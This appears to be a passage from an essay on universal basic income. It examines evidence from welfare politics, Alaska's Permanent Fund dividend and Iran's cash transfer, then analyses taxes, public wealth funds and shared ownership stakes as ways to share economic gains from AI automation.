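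On average, redistribution rose as transfers became less pro-poor until the concentration coefficient reached about −0.15, then fell. A flat payment has a coefficient of roughly 0, which is past that turning point. But these averages come from existing welfare states, which have large earnings-related pensions, so they can't show what a UBI would do.

Pensions may account for much of the paradox. Coady studied 28 high-income countries and found strong evidence for the paradox in social insurance, which is mostly pensions, but little in assistance for the poor. Even for insurance, the pattern disappeared when Coady compared each country with itself over time. *Redistribution in the Age of Globalization*, a defence of Korpi and Palme, fairly objects that such tests miss the mechanisms the theory proposes. But the few direct tests of those mechanisms, on class and public opinion, have given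 the theory little support either.

### American programmes since Reagan

Greenstein (2022), in *Targeting, Universalism, and Other Factors Affecting Social Programs’ Political Strength*, checked the old American political saying that "programs for the poor are poor programs" against federal budgets. Between 1979 and 2019, after allowing for inflation and population growth, spending on targeted programmes grew by 3.39 percent a year. Spending on the three main universal programmes, Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare (health insurance mainly for older people), grew by 2.36 percent.

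President Reagan and Congress cut food stamps and Medicaid in 1981 and 1982, but Congress expanded both programmes repeatedly during the rest of the decade. It cut Medicare spending in nine of the ten big budget bills between 1981 and the early 1990s. Congress also raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, which cuts the monthly pension of people born since 1960 by up to 14 percent if they retire by 67. Later laws that set automatic budget cuts spared Social Security and every major targeted entitlement, but not Medicare.

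Spending is an imperfect measure of a programme's political strength. Medicaid, the largest targeted programme, grew partly because health care became more expensive. Universal programmes were also much larger to begin with, so politicians who needed savings could save more by cutting them.

The targeted programmes that did well helped workers or children, and they provided food, medical care or tax credits rather than plain cash. Most also covered people well above the poverty line. In 2021 a couple with two children could receive the EITC, the tax credit for low-paid workers, with an income of up to $53,865. Cash welfare, which goes to very poor families with little or no earnings, lost 78 percent of its real funding between 1993 and 2016. Unemployment insurance also did badly, although it is universal. From 2011 to 2019, only 27 percent of unemployed people received it in an average month.

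Greenstein argues that a program's political support depends at least as much on whether recipients work and whether the benefit is cash as on the income limit. Surveys have long found Americans hostile to giving cash to people who could work but don't, but willing to help the same families with food and health care. Giving cash to people without jobs therefore hurts support for a UBI, although paying everyone else as well helps.

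More recent events support the old saying. According to CSPI's *Big Beautiful Bill threats SNAP, school meals and more*, the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 cut federal money for food stamps by $186 billion through 2034, the largest cut in the programme's history. The law also cut Medicaid, which Greenstein had cited as proof that targeted benefits can survive politically. Congress did not cut Social Security pensions, though Senate rules forbid changes to them in that kind of bill.

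### Would a majority choose a UBI?

The history of American programmes suggests that a benefit needs the middle class but not the rich. Cremer and Roeder (2015), in *Means Testing versus Basic Income*, reached the same conclusion with a voting model made up of people with no income, a middle group, and a rich minority. Unlike Gelbach and Pritchett, they let the public vote on the type of scheme and how strictly to means-test, as well as on the tax rate. In the model, stigma makes a means-tested dollar worth less than a dollar to its recipient.

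In this model, the middle group votes for a means-tested scheme that pays it full benefits and excludes only the rich. A UBI wins only if stigma reduces the value of a means-tested dollar to a fraction smaller than the share of the population that receives the benefit. If 70 percent of people would receive it, stigma would have to destroy more than 30 percent of its value. Cremer and Roeder cite a 1987 estimate that American recipients valued a dollar of food stamps at about 96 cents. They also doubt that a benefit most people receive could be very shameful.

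Suppose the middle group earns 60 percent of the mean income and recipients value a means-tested dollar at 96 cents. Voters in the model would then choose a 20 percent tax to fund a UBI, which would pay everyone 16 percent of mean income. They would choose a 28 percent tax to fund a means-tested scheme, which would pay 29 percent of mean income to 70 percent of people. Both the poor and the middle group would prefer the means-tested scheme.

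But Cremer and Roeder apply the same flat tax to both schemes, so the only way to make the rich contribute more is to exclude them from the payment. A government could instead pay the rich the same 29 percent and collect it back with an extra tax on them, leaving everyone's net income unchanged. Voters who understood this would have no reason to prefer either scheme except stigma, which would favour the UBI. But voters may not see that the schemes are equivalent, since most of the Harvard students whom Mankiw asked to choose between two equivalent plans did not.

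Support for a UBI varies between countries. In 2016 the European Social Survey asked people in more than twenty countries about a tax-funded UBI that would replace many other benefits. About four fifths of Lithuanians were in favour, but only about a third of Norwegians. Norway and Sweden, which have universal welfare states, were among the least enthusiastic. People who already have good benefits may see little to gain from a scheme that would replace them. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 45 percent of adults favoured $1,000 a month for every adult citizen and 54 percent opposed it.

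People can also support a UBI without preferring it to the alternatives. *Who's in for no strings* (Rincón García, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged policies with varying features. Groups that tend to support a UBI in surveys, such as left-wing and low-income people, did not inherently prefer it to other policies. Rincón García's explanation is that paying people who don't need the money, or who do nothing in return, offends common ideas about who deserves help. If so, universality and the lack of conditions, which are supposed to protect a UBI from stigma, make it harder to pass.

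How a UBI is described can change some people's minds about it. Catherine Thomas and her colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 1,888 American adults, published in 2023. Explaining that everyone would get the money, with no conditions, wasn't enough to win over conservatives or stop them from stereotyping recipients. Describing a UBI as a way to increase people's financial freedom reduced conservatives' opposition by about 0.36 standard deviations and their negative stereotypes about recipients by about 0.27.

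An appeal to freedom may therefore be more persuasive than an appeal to need, at least with this audience. But the participants heard one favourable description and answered straight away. In a real campaign they would also hear opponents talk about idle recipients and the size of the tax. The stereotypes may also have weakened for reasons mostly unrelated to universality, since campaigners could describe a payment to the poor as a source of freedom too.

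### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has made a universal payment for more than forty years, so its experience can show what models and surveys can't, which is what happens to such a payment once people are used to it.

In 1976, after the discovery of a giant oil field at Prudhoe Bay, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and other mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians may invest the principal but not spend it. Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to receive part of the earnings so they would have a personal reason to protect the fund from legislators. The first plan gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982, in *Zobel v. Williams*, and the state sent every eligible resident the same $1,000 that year.

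Under a formula in state law, officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21 percent of it, halve the result, and divide it among the eligible residents. Using five years of income keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment. Children get the same share as adults. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Under this formula the dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

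For decades Hammond's plan seemed to have worked, and the dividend looked politically secure. In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends, and more than 80 percent said no.

Then the price of oil collapsed, and the state lost most of its revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. The state constitution forbids legislators to commit revenue to a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The legislature must therefore approve the money every year, and the governor can veto it, regardless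 of the formula.

Legislators have not followed the formula since. In 2018 they began drawing about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year to pay for both dividends and public services, so the dividend now competes with schools and police for money. It reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, but fell to $1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have paid well over $3,000. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was worth about as little as the $331 paid in 1984.

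Receiving the same benefit gives people a common interest only until someone has to pay for it. In Alaska, cutting the dividend by $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 13 percent of income for a family earning $30,000 and 1.3 percent for one earning $300,000. The state has had no income tax since 1980, and one that raised the same sum would fall much more heavily on the higher-earning family. Well-off Alaskans also receive the dividend, but many of them have good reason to prefer a smaller one to a new tax.

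Alaskans feel strongly that the oil money is theirs, and that feeling has probably helped keep the dividend alive. No governor has abolished it, whereas state governments almost everywhere have let cash welfare for poor families shrink. But in the terms used earlier, Alaskans have a share in common property without a legal right to any particular amount. Supporters have tried several times to write the dividend into the state constitution, but no attempt has reached the voters.

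### Iran's cash transfer

Iran's government hardly had to decide to cut its payment. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had subsidised for decades, and gave people cash in compensation. Each person was due 455,000 rials a month, worth about $45 at the time, and the government paid the whole family's money into the bank account of the head of the household.

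The government had first planned to pay only poorer households. It sorted people into groups by the incomes they reported, but many objected to their classification, and officials couldn't check the reports. The payment became almost universal because targeting had failed. It was also extremely popular. When the government asked better-off people to give up the money in 2014, the great majority signed up for it again.

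The sum stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose. At 25 percent inflation, a fixed payment loses half its value in about three years, and Iran's inflation was well above that rate in several years. The scheme itself contributed to inflation, because the higher energy prices brought in less money than the payments cost and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover the gap. Sanctions and a falling currency made inflation worse. By 2021 the payment could buy about a tenth of what it had bought at the start.

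In 2022 the government ended more subsidies and introduced larger payments of 3 to 4 million rials a month. This time it left out the richest tenth of the population and gave the poorest three tenths more than the rest.

Iran's transfer reached nearly everyone and the public wanted to keep it, but the government did not raise the amount for more than a decade. Iran is not a democracy of the kind Korpi and Palme's theory requires, so it is a weak test of whether universal benefits win votes. Iran's case does show that a payment can remain an entitlement on paper while becoming nearly worthless. Linking the amount to prices by law would have prevented this, but only if the government also had a source of revenue that kept up with prices.

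## How would a basic income share the gains from automation?

A payment that keeps its value needs revenue that keeps growing, which Iran's transfer never had. Many UBI plans for rich countries would depend heavily on taxing wages. If machines take over much of the work, wages may shrink as a share of national income just as more people need the payment.

Wages spread income fairly widely because each person can sell only their own labour. People can accumulate shares, buildings and machines without limit and leave them to their children. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US estimates of the Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A shift of income from labour to capital therefore tends to increase inequality even if the ownership of capital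 doesn't change.

In the five-person example, suppose the people on 0, 20 and 40 have no income from capital. The person on 60 earns 50 in wages and 10 from capital, and the person on 130 earns 60 in wages and 70 from capital. Automation then halves everyone's wages and multiplies income from capital by five. Total income nearly doubles, from 250 to 485, but the person who had 20 now gets 10 and the person who had 40 gets 20, while the richest gets 380.

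| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 170 | 85 |
| Total income from capital | 80 | 400 |
| Gini before taxes and payments | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Payment per person from a 25% tax on wages | 8.5 | 4.25 |
| Payment per person from a 25% tax on capital income | 4 | 20 |

Automation halves the UBI if the government taxes wages to fund it, but multiplies it by five if the government taxes capital income instead. With the capital income tax, nobody ends up poorer than before automation. The person who used to earn 40 now has 20 in wages and 20 from the payment, and everybody else gains. This relies on the large assumption that the tax doesn't drive capital abroad or discourage investment.

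### The American figures so far

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 percent in November 2026, low by historical standards (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). But in the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits were only 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year this share falls below half since records began in 1929.

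Neither number measures the effect of AI. The pay figure leaves out the earnings of self-employed people, and it can fall because profits rise for reasons unrelated to automation. But together they show that labour's share can decline while nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, modelled another way workers can lose out without becoming unemployed. In their model, people whose tasks AI can do, such as customer service staff and routine coders, move to other work at lower wages. Wages rise faster than GDP for the engineers who build AI, and in line with GDP for nurses, managers and others whom AI doesn't replace. If the real economy behaves like this, a government that waits for mass unemployment before sharing the gains may wait too long.

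### What AI companies and politicians have proposed

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI might bring very fast growth together with extreme inequality that would be hard to undo. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects that a large part of the workforce will need long-term income support. He suggests a UBI funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. The US taxes capital gains only when an owner sells, so a higher rate could miss much of the new wealth unless Congress also changed that rule.

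Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that matches policies to three levels of unemployment. At about 5 percent, it would expand the investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for newborns, first to young adults and workers in exposed jobs and eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts could also hold shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to displaced workers who had used it up, and to new workers who could document a job search.

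Anthropic considers a UBI only in its most severe scenario, when unemployment passes its historical peaks. Even then, a UBI is one of several options, along with AI wealth funds and shares for workers, and Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. It does make a good argument for a flat payment at that stage. When people have been out of work for years, it becomes hard to justify basing their benefits on what they used to earn, so Anthropic would let benefits converge on a common floor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, the company also promises $200 million for research, including large policy trials.

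In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a plan centred on a public wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. It would buy long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. But The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI left the question of financing to policymakers and AI companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Fortune (2026), critics saw them as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

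Equity in AI companies is one possible source of money for a basic income. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds. In August, OpenAI gave grants to 14 outside projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One will study how AI could change the balance of tax revenue between wages, profits and capital gains, and another will compare ways of spreading ownership. Their results are due in 2027.

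Altman, who helped fund the OpenResearch cash trial, wondered on the All-In podcast in 2024 whether people might one day receive "universal basic compute", a share of the computing power behind an AI model that they could use, sell or give away. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* makes a related case that access to AI helps people test a business idea before they have capital or staff.

Universal basic compute is not a UBI, because it isn't cash. If people can sell their share easily, the difference is small, since most would sell what they didn't need at the market price. If they can't sell it, the share is worth a lot to a programmer and very little to someone who needs to pay the rent. A fixed amount of AI use would lose its money value as AI got cheaper, whereas a fixed percentage of the world's computers would grow with the industry.

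At a Paris technology conference in 2024, Elon Musk predicted a "universal high income" because robots and AI would make goods and services plentiful. But plentiful goods would not necessarily reach everyone, so a high income for all would still need to be funded by a tax or a shared ownership stake.

Some politicians have taken up these ideas. Brookings, the American think tank, lists taxes on companies' AI use and public wealth funds among current proposals, some of which elected officials or candidates support. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, has proposed an "AI dividend" that would begin once certain economic triggers were met. In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood told the Financial Times in January 2026 that workers in industries hit by AI might need some sort of basic income as well as retraining. A payment only to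 those workers would be a guaranteed income for a chosen group rather than a UBI.

A trigger saves money while jobs are plentiful, but it means the payment is not already in place when someone loses their income. It also needs an indicator that moves at the right time. Anthropic uses the unemployment rate because it is familiar and governments measure it regularly, but recommends watching wages and labour's share of income as well, because unemployment alone can miss a change like the one in 2026. Unemployment was 4.3 percent when Anthropic published its framework, according to Fortune (2026), and has since fallen to a full percentage point below the mildest of the three scenarios, even as labour's share has dropped below half.

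### How far capital's share could rise

Growiec and colleagues compared these kinds of policy in a single model, and asked which would still work if AI could do every essential task. Their economy produces goods with machines and cognitive work, meaning the instructions that tell the machines what to do. People or AI can supply the cognitive work. Machines include buildings, robots and the computers on which AI runs, but not the AI software itself. One version of the model has the production function

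Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines, S is the amount of cognitive work, and α sets the weight of machines in production. θ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Growiec and colleagues assume that θ is negative, so more cognitive work is of little use without more machines to carry out the resulting instructions. Machine owners then receive a share α(K/Y)^θ of all income.

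What happens to that share depends on how AI combines with people:

- **AI as a tool.** People must take part in every task. AI becomes plentiful and human work stays scarce, so workers keep a stable share of income. Inequality rises for a while and then falls back.
- **Partial automation.** AI does some essential tasks alone, but others still need a person. Workers move to those tasks and earn good wages, because output can't grow without them. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease. Workers keep a share here too, though the period of high inequality may last longer.
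- **Full automation.** AI does everything, so human work is no longer scarce. Software can run on any suitable computer, and the shortage is now of computers and robots. The share going to machine owners rises towards 100 percent, while the shares of workers and of AI software fall towards zero.

The last result is surprising because it means the software would end up earning almost nothing. Suppose that θ is −1, α is 0.4, there is one unit of machines, and AI supplies all the cognitive work. The table shows what happens as AI improves and how much a 20 percent tax on each source would raise.

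| Cognitive work | Output | Machine owners' share of income | Tax on machine income, as a share of all income | Tax on AI software income, as a share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 40% | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2.17 | 87% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 2.46 | 99% | 20% | 0.3% |

A hundredfold increase in cognitive work multiplies output by only two and a half, because there aren't enough machines to put that work to use. Owners of the scarce machines collect nearly all the income.

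The result depends on AI improving faster than people can build machines. If investors built machines as fast as AI improved, the ratio between the two would stay constant and so would their shares of income, with software keeping a substantial part. Growiec and colleagues' baseline assumptions include equal long-run growth of machines and cognitive work, which is hard to reconcile with a machine share that approaches 100 percent. A very high capital share is a plausible outcome of full automation, but their model doesn't show that all of it must go to machines rather than software.

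### Which taxes would last?

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It looks like an attractive way to pay for a UBI in the short run. A handful of companies own the leading models, so income from AI is even more concentrated than income from other capital, and taxing it reduces inequality more per dollar. In the long run, by the logic of the table, the tax base gradually disappears. Growiec and colleagues rank the token tax as the least effective policy in their survey.

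Their verdict is probably too harsh for a real token tax. In the model, software and computers earn separate incomes, but the price of a token also covers the chips and electricity that produced it, so a tax on that price falls partly on machines, the lasting tax base. The model also assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, but a few AI companies with little competition might charge much more. As AI gets cheaper, a tax set as a percentage of the price raises less per token, while a fixed charge becomes very large relative to the price. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10 percent of a price of $10 and 1,000 percent of a price of 10 cents.

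A tax on computers and robots, or on capital income generally, avoids this problem because its base grows as automation spreads. Growiec and colleagues discuss a more unusual version from "Plan A", a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the total number of robots and AI computers, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The economic effect is similar to that of a capital tax that funds a UBI, but the permits are harder to evade because companies have to pay before they build.

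Land can't move abroad to avoid a tax. But Growiec and colleagues cite estimates that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, a share that has been fairly flat. A tax on natural resources could pay for a large UBI only if automation made land much scarcer.

A tax on consumption may suit the transition better. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose 2026 work Growiec and colleagues summarise, argue that it should raise much of the revenue as wages shrink, because a constant rate doesn't discourage investment. They expect it to fail under full automation if AI systems use a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption. A government would then have to tax capital directly.

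In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI displaces some workers and benefits others. If AI producers compete, there are no excess profits to tax, so the government has to compensate displaced workers by taxing the highly paid people who build AI. A monopoly makes profits, but they are too small to cover the losses until AI adoption is further along, so the government still needs to tax those well-paid workers at first. If the model is right, a government that planned to fund a UBI from AI company profits alone would initially come up short.

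How the tax should change over time depends on its aim. To keep displaced workers at their old living standard, the tax rate on the winners would rise at first and then fall, because a richer economy can meet a fixed target more easily. To give every worker an equal share of the gains, the rate would have to keep rising as AI improved. The first approach is a safety net, while the second is closer to what advocates mean when they call a UBI a dividend.

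### Keeping the payment in step with growth

Linking a payment to prices, which Iran failed to do, wouldn't stop it from shrinking relative to average income if AI made the economy much richer. Suppose a UBI starts at 20 percent of average income and rises only with prices. If real income per person grows by 2 percent a year, the payment is worth 16 percent of average income after ten years. If it grows by 10 percent a year, the payment is worth less than 8 percent. Recipients could still buy the same goods, but they would have no share in the growth.

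To prevent this, Growiec and colleagues want to tie a UBI to total output or to income from capital. Once nearly all income comes from capital, the two are nearly the same. Before then, a payment linked to capital income rises faster than one linked to output as automation spreads, but it also falls in a slump. To give people a steady income, a government would have to average capital income over several years, as Alaska's formula does.

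Growiec and colleagues also expect capital owners to lobby against indexation, because they would gain if the payment grew more slowly than their incomes. A rule that needs no yearly vote would be harder to weaken, though Alaska's legislature stopped following its own formula.

Growiec and colleagues also say that a UBI by itself has no effect on inequality, because adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) unchanged. That is true of raw incomes, but they set out to use a measure that stays the same when all incomes grow in proportion, which they get by dividing each income by the mean. An equal payment raises the mean, so inequality falls on that measure.

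Before automation, the five people's incomes had a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,000. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives a scaled variance of 0.8. If an outside donor gave each person 12.5, the variance would still be 2,000, but the mean would rise to 62.5 and the scaled variance would fall to 0.51. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini would be "slightly affected". In this example it falls by a fifth, from 0.48 to 0.38. Their broader point still holds, because a government without an outside donor has to raise the money itself, and how much further inequality falls depends on which tax it chooses.

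### A stake instead of a tax

Universal basic capital gives every person an ownership stake that pays a return. The government arranges from the start for everyone to own part of the companies that profit from AI and robots, instead of taxing those profits each year. The payments then grow automatically with capital income.

A shared stake in capital can have the same effect on incomes as a tax-funded UBI. In the automated version of the five-person economy, capital earns 400. If the government taxes a quarter of that and shares it equally, each person gets 20. If it transfers a quarter of the shares to a fund and divides the dividends equally, each person also gets 20. Growiec and colleagues find the same result in their model, as long as the UBI keeps pace with capital income. A tax and a stake differ in whether owners can avoid them, who votes the shares, and how easily a later government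 can take the money away.

Korinek and Lockwood see a further advantage in acting early. Nobody knows how much AI will earn, and a stake acts like insurance because it pays little if AI earns little and a great deal if AI comes to dominate the economy. The government would also avoid high capital taxes later, which might discourage investment. But if the state buys the shares, taxpayers bear the cost, and if companies have to hand them over, existing shareholders lose value much as they would under a tax.

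The proposals so far are very small. If the leading AI companies were worth a combined $5 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $250 billion, and a 4 percent return would pay out $10 billion a year, or about $30 for each American. The same 5 percent stake would pay everyone $1,000 a year only if the companies were worth around $170 trillion. Returns in an economy transformed by AI could be far above 4 percent, but the stake would still have to be many times larger to replace anybody's wages.

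Individual accounts start even smaller. If the government puts $1,000 into a newborn's account and the money grows by 7 percent a year, the account will hold about $3,400 when the child turns 18. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and won't cushion people who lose their jobs soon.

Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Anthropic would let people draw on their accounts for retraining, relocation and other costs of changing jobs. Someone who spends the account on a course and still can't find work would have neither wages nor capital. Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal by Garman (2025) in which large firms give part of their market value to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. A shared fund whose principal nobody can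 withdraw protects people from using up their capital, but gives them less control over their money.

### Would a basic income slow the layoffs?

Sharing the gains from automation is a separate problem from stopping companies from automating too much. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which companies make deeper cuts of this kind than even their owners would want, and a UBI does nothing to stop them.

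In the model, several identical companies sell the same product and choose how many tasks to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves w − c. Each further task is harder to automate, and the constant k describes how quickly that cost rises. But workers who lose their pay also buy less. Each automated task reduces spending in the industry by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here λ is the part of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the part of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace. With N companies, a company that lays off a worker loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest of ℓ. So each company automates a share (w − c − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, although their combined profits would be highest at (w − c − ℓ)/k.

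Take seven companies, with w and k equal to 1, c equal to 0.3, λ equal to 0.5 and η equal to 0.3. Each automated task then reduces spending by 0.35. Every company automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for all of them. Workers' total income, including what replaces their lost pay, falls to 55 percent of its level before automation, compared with 76 percent if every company automated 35 percent of its tasks. The companies also make only about a quarter of the extra profit they could have made at 35 percent. No company can gain by holding back alone, because the others' layoffs would still reduce its sales.

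A UBI adds the same amount to spending however many people have jobs. Each company gets its share of that money whether or not it automates another task, so the gain from automating doesn't change, and the companies still replace 65 percent of the work. People have more to live on, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count as a benefit. But if the extra spending makes the industry profitable enough to attract new companies, each one bears a smaller share of the damage and excess automation grows.

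Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs do narrow the gap between how much companies automate and the best level. If wage insurance or severance pay raised η from 0.3 to 0.8, companies would automate 69 percent of tasks and the best level would rise to 60 percent, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 9. A tax of 0.30 per automated task would remove it. Anthropic's earlier list of economic policy ideas included taxes on automation for a similar reason, to offset the costs of rapid automation to displaced workers.

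A UBI's effect on automation depends on how the model treats its funding. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat both the payment and the proceeds of a profit tax as fixed additions to spending. But they also find that excess automation shrinks if companies give workers a share of their profits, because layoffs that damage everyone's profits then reduce workers' spending too. A profit tax that pays for a UBI reduces excess automation in much the same way, but only slightly. If the government took 25 percent of profits and paid it to the same workers, the seven companies would automate 64.4 percent of tasks instead of 65 percent.

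A tax on wages would also reduce the loss of spending. Under a 25 percent flat tax, someone who loses a wage of 40 stops paying 10 in tax, so their income falls by only 30. The tax works like partial wage insurance, provided the government finds other revenue to keep the UBI at its old level. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result concerns one way of modelling a UBI, not every design.

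Several other assumptions matter at least as much. The model covers one industry in one period and assumes that owners spend none of their profits on that industry's products. If owners spend more, or wages fall as people compete for the remaining jobs, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't disappear. Higher AI productivity makes it worse, because each company tries to take customers from the others and none succeeds, although the model doesn't count buyers' gains from lower prices. The trap also depends on displaced workers ending up with less income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little. Past layoffs have usually left workers worse off, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement on the scale their model requires hasn't happened yet.

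The model is therefore a good reason not to expect a UBI to slow layoffs, but it is no reason to reject one. A government that wanted to slow layoffs would also need a tax on automation or support for displaced workers.

### Capital that leaves and capital that foreigners own

Companies can move machines to a country with lower taxes much more easily than workers can move there. If one government taxes capital to pay for a UBI, companies may build their next data centre elsewhere or book their profits there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the same problem with an automation tax adopted by only one country, and suggest border charges like those some governments use for carbon. International agreement would help both kinds of tax, but it will be hard to reach because countries compete for AI investment.

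A government can also base what companies owe on something they can't move. Garman would base each company's contribution to the public fund on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters wouldn't reduce what it owes. Consumption taxes work similarly because they depend on where customers live.

A more basic difficulty for most countries is that few of the owners live there. If foreigners owned the capital that earns the richest person 350 in the automated five-person economy, the five people's combined income would fall from 485 to 135. The Gini would also fall, from 0.68 to 0.50, but only because the largest income would go abroad. A 25 percent tax on the capital income that stayed in the country would pay each person 2.5 instead of 20.

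Growiec and colleagues find this effect in their equations, and point out that it would be the same if the income went to AI systems that owned property and reinvested it for their own purposes. In either case, people in the country can share only the income that still reaches them.

A country without AI companies of its own could still tax the foreign owner's income at source, or tax the AI services that its residents buy. A government can charge a token tax wherever the customer is, an advantage that the long-run comparison leaves out. Local businesses might pay much of the tax through higher prices, though, and a small country has little power to make a foreign company absorb the cost.

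American proposals for a public wealth fund would pay American citizens, even though people all over the world buy AI services and lose work to them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that the solutions "must ultimately be global" in a document that deals mostly with the United States. People elsewhere would depend on their own governments' ability to tax foreign companies, or on those companies or their home governments deciding to share the money.

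## Would a basic income paid from AI profits leave people dependent?

If AI companies or foreign governments merely choose to share their profits, the people who receive the money depend on that choice. They would be in a stronger position if they had a claim to the profits. Many supporters of an AI dividend think everyone already has such a claim, because companies built their models from things the public made, paid for or inherited.

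### What is the public owed?

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. According to The Next Web (2026), the bill traces AI's economic value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and lists the books, songs, journalism, code and research that companies used for training. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* includes a remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI that the models learned from the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, adds publicly funded research to the list and asks for a permanent, unconditional income.

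Part of this is a claim by writers and artists to be paid for work that earned them nothing when it was used. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, point out that developers have collected most of their training text from the web for almost nothing, and argue that paying the people who wrote it should be the largest cost of building a model. The main payment so far is Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares this with the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for.

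These are good reasons to pay royalties, but royalties would go mostly to people who have published a lot, and people who have published nothing would get none. It would also be very hard to work out what each author is due. Leaving one novelist's books out of the training data would barely change a model, so payments based on each person's separate effect would be close to zero for everyone, even though the model could not exist without their combined writing. One reasonable answer is to pay the authors as a group. In a rich country, where most people have written something online, that group includes most of the public, so an equal dividend could be a rough substitute for individual royalties.

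In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world, including people who have written nothing, is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments concerns what they call the global tree of knowledge. AI builds on mathematics that goes back to Leibniz and Boole, and on a publicly funded system that keeps knowledge open. In their view, people who draw on that system owe something back to it. Many people outside research also support the system, including teachers, transport workers, taxpayers and the miners who dig up the minerals in computers.

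Robert Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they merely happen to receive. He thought that if your neighbours broadcast music over loudspeakers in the street, they can't make you take a turn running the system just because you enjoyed listening. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike passive listeners, gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

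This reply is convincing, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people may disagree about how much companies owe beyond the wages and taxes they already pay, and about whether everyone should get the same amount. They also accept that it is hard to show that fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands have all contributed. They suggest either presuming that everyone has a share, since nobody can trace who contributed what, or adding Paine's premise that natural resources belong to everyone.

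The claim could also lead to something other than cash. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) starts from the same premise about public knowledge but argues for a right to use AI, much as public libraries give everyone access to books. A company could therefore say that its free chatbot already meets the claim. That would be a poor answer to a translator who lost customers to a system trained partly on her published work, because she, unlike most people whose knowledge others reuse, has lost something by it.

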